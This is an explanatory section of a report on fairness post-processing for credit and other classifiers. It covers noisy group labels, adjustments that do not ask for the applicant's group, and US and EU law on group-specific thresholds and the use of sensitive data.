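### Errors in the recorded group

Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, studied a lender that fits flip probabilities to records with some wrong groups, then applies them to applicants whose true group it knows. This could happen if a program guessed the groups in the old records but new applicants state their own. They proved that neither gap in error rates can grow if two conditions hold:

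- Among people with the same true group and outcome, errors in the recorded group are unrelated to the model's decision.
- For each outcome, the shares of the two groups with a wrong label add up to no more than 1, and neither share is 1.

The second condition is mild, since it holds even if 45% of each group has the wrong label. The proof also shows that the remaining gap is at most the original gap multiplied by the sum of two shares: the share of people recorded in A who belong to B, and the share recorded in B who belong to A.

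Suppose the invented lender's records give the wrong group for 10% of the people in every cell. They list 470 repayers under A, of whom 20 (4.3%) belong to B, and 230 under B, of whom 50 (21.7%) belong to A. With these error rates, flipping reduces the gap from 0.20 to at most 0.052.

Some gap remains because the errors mix the groups and make them look more alike. The recorded true positive rates are 0.79 and 0.64 instead of 0.80 and 0.60, so the program corrects a gap of 0.15 and leaves one of 0.05. It also makes 395 mistakes instead of 420 with correct records, because it refuses fewer repayers in A. In simulations, Awasthi and colleagues also usually found that wrong labels left more of the gap in place without reducing accuracy further. They proved the accuracy result only for four cells of equal size with the same error rate.

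If the errors are related to the model's decisions, even a few can do harm. In one of their examples, two groups are of equal size, and the model approves 65% of repayers in the first, 60% in the second, and no defaulters in either. The records are correct except that 15% of the first group's refused repayers, or 5% of all its repayers, are listed in the second group. The measured approval rates for repayers become 69% and 57%, so the program cancels 17% of the first group's approvals. That group's real rate falls to 54%, which takes it from 5 percentage points above the second group to 6 below.

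Such errors are likely when a program infers a person's group from features the model also uses. If postcode affects both the inferred group and the score, members of B who live among members of A are more likely both to be recorded as A and to get a loan. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that inferring race from surnames is safer when the model relies on income.

They also tested the method on a survey of drug use among 1,885 people and predicted each person's sex from personality traits. The prediction was wrong for 40% of people. For amphetamines, the adjustment still reduced the gap in true positive rates from 0.085 to 0.076 and the gap in false positive rates from 0.106 to 0.065. For cannabis, the gap in false positive rates grew from 0.052 to 0.073. They attribute the increase to small samples, since the gap also grew when they used people's actual sex.

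The theorem covers only two groups, ignores sampling error, and requires each person's true group at decision time. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020) shows that if the lender also uses noisy group membership to make decisions, and treats it as correct, ordinary post-processing provides no fairness guarantee for the true groups.

Their remedy works when the lender knows how often the labels are wrong. For example, applicants might use a randomising device that reports their true group with a set probability and another group otherwise, so that nobody can be sure of any individual's group. The lender can then calculate the true groups' error rates from those of the recorded groups, and use the results to fit the flip probabilities. With two groups, the bound that Mozannar and colleagues give for measuring a gap requires about five times as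 many records as accurate labels would if the labels are right 75% of the time, and 81 times as many if they are right 60% of the time. Halving the rarest cell's share of the population multiplies the requirement by 16, so the method suits a few large groups better than many small ones.

### Adjustments that do not ask for the group

A lender can instead predict each applicant's group from other features. Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, give each decision a "bias score" and reverse those with the highest scores. For demographic parity, when group A has the higher approval rate, an approved applicant's bias score is

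(probability of being in A / A's share of the population − probability of being in B / B's share) / (2p − 1),

where p is the applicant's ordinary score. For a refused applicant, the numerator changes sign and the denominator is 1 − 2p. The numerator reflects how much reversing the decision would narrow the gap, and the denominator how much accuracy it would cost.

Suppose the invented lender has approved two people who each have a 90% chance of belonging to A. Their scores are 0.55 and 0.75, which give them bias scores of 9.1 and 1.8. With a cutoff of 5, only the person who scored 0.55 loses the loan.

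The lender fits one number for demographic parity or equal opportunity, and two for equalised odds. But it also needs a model that predicts the group, or the group and outcome together, which weakens the argument that post-processing is too simple to overfit. For the Adult census records, Chen and colleagues used networks with 108 inputs and 8 hidden units, which have about 900 parameters if there is one hidden layer.

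Some protection remains, because the lender fits the last one or two numbers to validation records that list people's true groups. According to the analysis of this method, errors in the predicted probabilities mainly reduce accuracy, while how far the gap exceeds its limit depends on the number of validation records. With LinearPost, these errors also affect the gap.

The results only partly fit this account. One task was to recognise a "big nose" equally well in men and women in CelebA photographs. With the equalised-odds gap limited to 5 percentage points, the method reduced the gap from 44.9 to 4.3 points and lowered accuracy only from 84.1% to 83.3%. Ordinary flipping reduced the gap to 0.5 points but lowered accuracy to 78.2%, partly because it aimed for exact equality. However, across six tasks with three limits each, the gap on test photographs exceeded the limit in 11 of 18 cases,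 by up to 3 points. On COMPAS, with 1,056 validation records, the method missed its demographic parity targets by a wider margin and did worse than a post-processing method that used each defendant's race.

*CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) uses the base model to score each person twice, once as a member of each group, and averages the two scores without fitting anything further. An applicant who would score 0.54 as a member of A and 0.46 as a member of B gets 0.50, whichever group they belong to. In nine combinations of dataset and model, this reduced the gap in positive decisions by up to 38% and the average gap in error rates by up to 45%. Accuracy stayed within 0.5 percentage points of the original.

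The adjustment itself cannot overfit because it has nothing to fit, but the lender cannot use it to aim for a particular gap. Averaging removes only the direct effect of membership, so the groups' scores will still differ if their incomes or postcodes do. If the base model does not take membership as an input, the two scores being averaged are identical and the method changes nothing.

The table compares these methods with those that need the group, for two groups.

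| Method | Group of each new applicant | Numbers learned |
|---|---|---|
| Group thresholds | Needed | 2 |
| Equalised-odds flipping | Needed | 4 |
| Bias scores | Not needed | 1 or 2, plus a model that predicts the group |
| *FRAPPÉ* with a linear correction | Not needed | 101 with 100 features |
| Averaging over both groups | Not needed | None, but the base model must take the group as an input |

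If a lender has no group records, it may have to guess membership even to measure a gap. A common method in American finance estimates race from surname and address. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2022) warn in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* that a yes-or-no guess can give a misleading audit even if the program making it was trained to be as accurate as possible. For instance, a program that guesses from addresses will mostly find members of B who live in neighbourhoods where B is the majority. If those members are poorer than the rest, the audit will overstate the gap.

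They therefore use probabilities, counting someone with a 30% chance of belonging to B as 0.3 of a member. For demographic parity, the probabilities need to be right on average among the people each candidate model would approve, but they need not identify individuals well. Someone with true group data still has to train the program that produces these probabilities.

### The law in the United States

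The clearest ban on group thresholds is in employment law. Under section 2000e-2(l) of *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, employers may not adjust scores on employment tests, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a model's score counts as a test score, this also rules out recalibrating scores or flipping predictions by group. The list does not include age or disability, which other statutes cover.

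Employers still have reason to measure gaps. Subsection (k) of the same section prohibits practices that have a disparate impact, meaning that they disadvantage one of these groups even if the rule is the same for everyone, unless the employer shows that they are job-related and necessary. Federal guidelines on employee selection, still in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR) in June 2026, also treat unjustified adverse impact as discrimination. An employer that finds a gap can look for a better test or model to use for everyone, but it cannot close the gap by setting a different cutoff for one group.

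An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which criticises the change. The order does not repeal subsection (k), so disparate-impact claims in employment still have a statutory basis.

Credit rules have changed more. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. A final rule of April 2026 removed the "effects test" from the regulation and declared that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The rule took effect on 21 July. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement.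 Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether courts will accept this reading of the Act.

The new rule gives American lenders less legal reason to look for gaps between groups, and it does not allow them to close those gaps by setting different thresholds by race or sex. It also narrows the nearest lawful alternative, special purpose credit programmes, which offer credit to people who might otherwise not get it. Lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for these programmes.

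Measuring disparities is also difficult because Regulation B limits the collection of protected information, though it has provisions for self-testing and monitoring. According to Mozannar and colleagues, credit card companies previously had to prove that they did not discriminate by race but had no right to ask about it.

### The law in the European Union

European law has made it easier to use sensitive data against bias. Ethnic origin, religion and health are among the "special categories" of personal data, which organisations may process only on limited grounds. The AI Act of 2024 let developers of high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring, process this data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced this provision with a new Article 4a, which also covers organisations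 that use high-risk systems, as well as developers and users of other AI systems.

The amendment came into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The main duties for high-risk systems will apply only from 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. An organisation that relies on Article 4a must meet all of these conditions:

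- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- It limits re-use of the data and applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- It controls and documents access to the data.
- It does not pass the data to other parties or give them access.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
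- Its records explain why it needed the data.

These terms are better suited to measuring bias and fitting a correction than to making decisions about applicants. A lender could use the ethnicity in past records to fit a correction that works without knowing an applicant's ethnicity, then delete the ethnicity data. Group-specific thresholds would require the ethnicity of every new applicant for as long as the thresholds were in use, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to delete. The ban on sharing would also make it hard for a lender to send ethnicity data to the vendor that supplies its scores.

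Article 4a does not cover sex or age, because they are not special categories of data, but ordinary data protection rules still apply to them. The article governs only data processing. European equality law determines whether using different thresholds for different groups is unlawful discrimination.

### Are group thresholds themselves discrimination?

Opponents of group thresholds consider it the most direct form of discrimination to treat applicants with the same score differently because of their group, whatever the lender's motive. The refused applicant from group A did not cause the gap and may be no better off than the approved applicant from group B. Congress took a similar view of employment tests when it banned different cutoffs for different groups in 1991.

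Defenders reply that using the same threshold for everyone does not make a decision neutral. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that employers could not keep tests that appeared neutral, and were even intended to be, if they preserved the effects of past discrimination. A single threshold can preserve those effects when the score reflects unequal access to schooling or credit.

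In the 1980s, US public employment offices converted aptitude test scores into percentiles within each applicant's own racial group. According to the National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law*, the Departments of Labor and Justice reached opposite conclusions about whether such adjustments were legal and fair.

The defence is strongest when a different threshold only corrects miscalibration, but the American employment ban has no exception for that case. An employer whose test understates women's performance would have to find a better test, even if simply adjusting the scores by sex would make them more accurate.

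Predicting group membership does not avoid the objection to using it. A lender using a bias score can deny someone a loan partly because they probably belong to A, and may deny a member of B a loan partly because they resemble members of A. A court might well regard this as a decision based on group membership. The objection is weaker against averaging over both groups, or choosing between models by their measured gaps, because every applicant then faces the same rule.
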